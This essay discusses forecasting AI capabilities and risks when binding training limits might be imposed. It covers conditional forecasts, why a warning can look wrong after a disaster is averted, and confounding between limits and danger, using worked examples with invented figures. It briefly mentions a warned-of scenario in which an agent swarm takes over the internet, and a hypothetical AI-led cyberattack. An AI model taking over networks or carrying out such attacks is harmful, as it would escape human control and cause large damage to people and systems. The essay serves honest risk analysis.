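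So far there's little sign that any of this has slowed development. METR's assessment of Anthropic found that progress was still running at about twice its earlier pace in the six weeks or so after Amodei's first essay. Kokotajlo complained that Amodei seemed to be waiting for others when he should lead. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, but they can observe rapid progress without slowing it. These proposals don't yet justify lowering a forecast of next year's models by much, but they still matter to forecasters because a binding limit could make the best extrapolation of capabilities wrong.

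Suppose a forecaster expects a capability index to rise 20 points in 2027 if there is no limit and 5 points if there is one, and puts the chance of a limit at 30%. The weighted average is 15.5 points, which is unlikely in either case. Giving both figures and the chance of a limit is more informative.

### Warnings that people act on

Amodei's warning was about what a swarm of agents could do within six to 12 months, a period that ends in September 2027. If no swarm has taken over the internet by then, many people will say he was wrong. He may have been, but safeguards could also have prevented a takeover, or the agents could have had the ability and never used it, which may leave no visible trace.

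When people act on a warning and no disaster follows, the warning can look wrong to the public even though the outcome is only weak evidence against it. Suppose one forecaster thinks the chance of a disaster within a year is 30% without a limit and 3% with one, while a sceptic thinks the chances are 2% and 1%. An observer initially finds them equally credible. If nobody imposes a limit and no disaster happens, the observer should lower the first forecaster's credibility from 50% to 0.70 / (0.70 + 0.98), or about 42%. If there is a limit and no disaster happens, it should fall only to 0.97 / (0.97 + 0.99), or about 49.5%.

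The Year 2000 problem led to a similar argument. Engineers spent years fixing software that stored dates with two-digit years, and then very little went wrong. Some people concluded that the warnings had been exaggerated, and others that the repairs had worked. Comparing countries gave better evidence. Some that had done much less to prepare also had few serious failures, which suggests that at least part of the spending was unnecessary. When a predicted harm doesn't happen, we shouldn't assume that the warning prevented it.

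A conditional forecast avoids part of the problem by stating what it assumes. A forecaster might say, "If no binding limit on training is in force in the United States by March 2027, there is a 30% chance of an AI-led cyberattack causing more than $100 billion in damage by the end of September." If a limit takes effect before then, the forecast is void and should not be counted as right or wrong. The forecaster can give a second probability, say 5%, for an attack if there is a limit. If the chance of a limit is 40%, the overall probability of such an attack is 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 5%, or 20%.

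A conditional forecast has to define its condition as precisely as the event it predicts. Amodei warned of growing damage if AI became more powerful "without the necessary guardrails". Sacks could argue that the White House accord already supplies them, while a critic could say that a voluntary, one-page agreement doesn't count. With a condition that loose, either side could declare the forecast void after seeing the result. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* has a milder version of this problem. The company expects its figures on AI-led research, oversight and computing power to shift if developers coordinate on pacing. Before anyone could score that expectation, the company would need to define coordination and say how far the figures would move.

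Conditional forecasts can also mislead anyone choosing a policy, because an outcome can be more likely under a policy without being caused by it. Alexander gives the example of asking whether the economy would be worse if Democrats won an election. The answer might be yes because a bad economy helps the opposition win, even if the winners do no harm. The same problem applies to limits on AI, since governments are more likely to impose them when AI already looks dangerous. The table uses invented figures, with each situation equally likely.

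| Situation | Chance of a limit | Chance of disaster without a limit | Chance of disaster with a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is very dangerous | 80% | 40% | 20% |
| AI is fairly safe | 10% | 2% | 1% |

The limit halves the danger in both situations. But most cases with a limit are ones in which AI is very dangerous, so the chance of disaster given a limit is about 18%, compared with 9% given no limit. A legislator who read only those two figures would wrongly conclude that limits double the danger. Both forecasts are correct, but comparing them doesn't show the effect of the limit.

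Forecasters can reduce the error by adding the causes of the limit to the condition. They might compare cases with and without a limit in which AI agents have equally long time horizons and have caused equally serious incidents. Ten yes-or-no conditions already give 1,024 combinations, too many for people to forecast with care, but Alexander notes that AI systems could forecast them all at modest cost. At least one company already tries something like this, although nobody has studied how well it works.

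Checking such forecasts is hard because history happens only once. The Forecasting Research Institute is therefore testing AI forecasters on Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and play on. In the real world, the closest substitute would be to compare developers or countries, if they adopt limits at different times. That comparison would be imperfect because the first to act will probably be those that already see the most danger.
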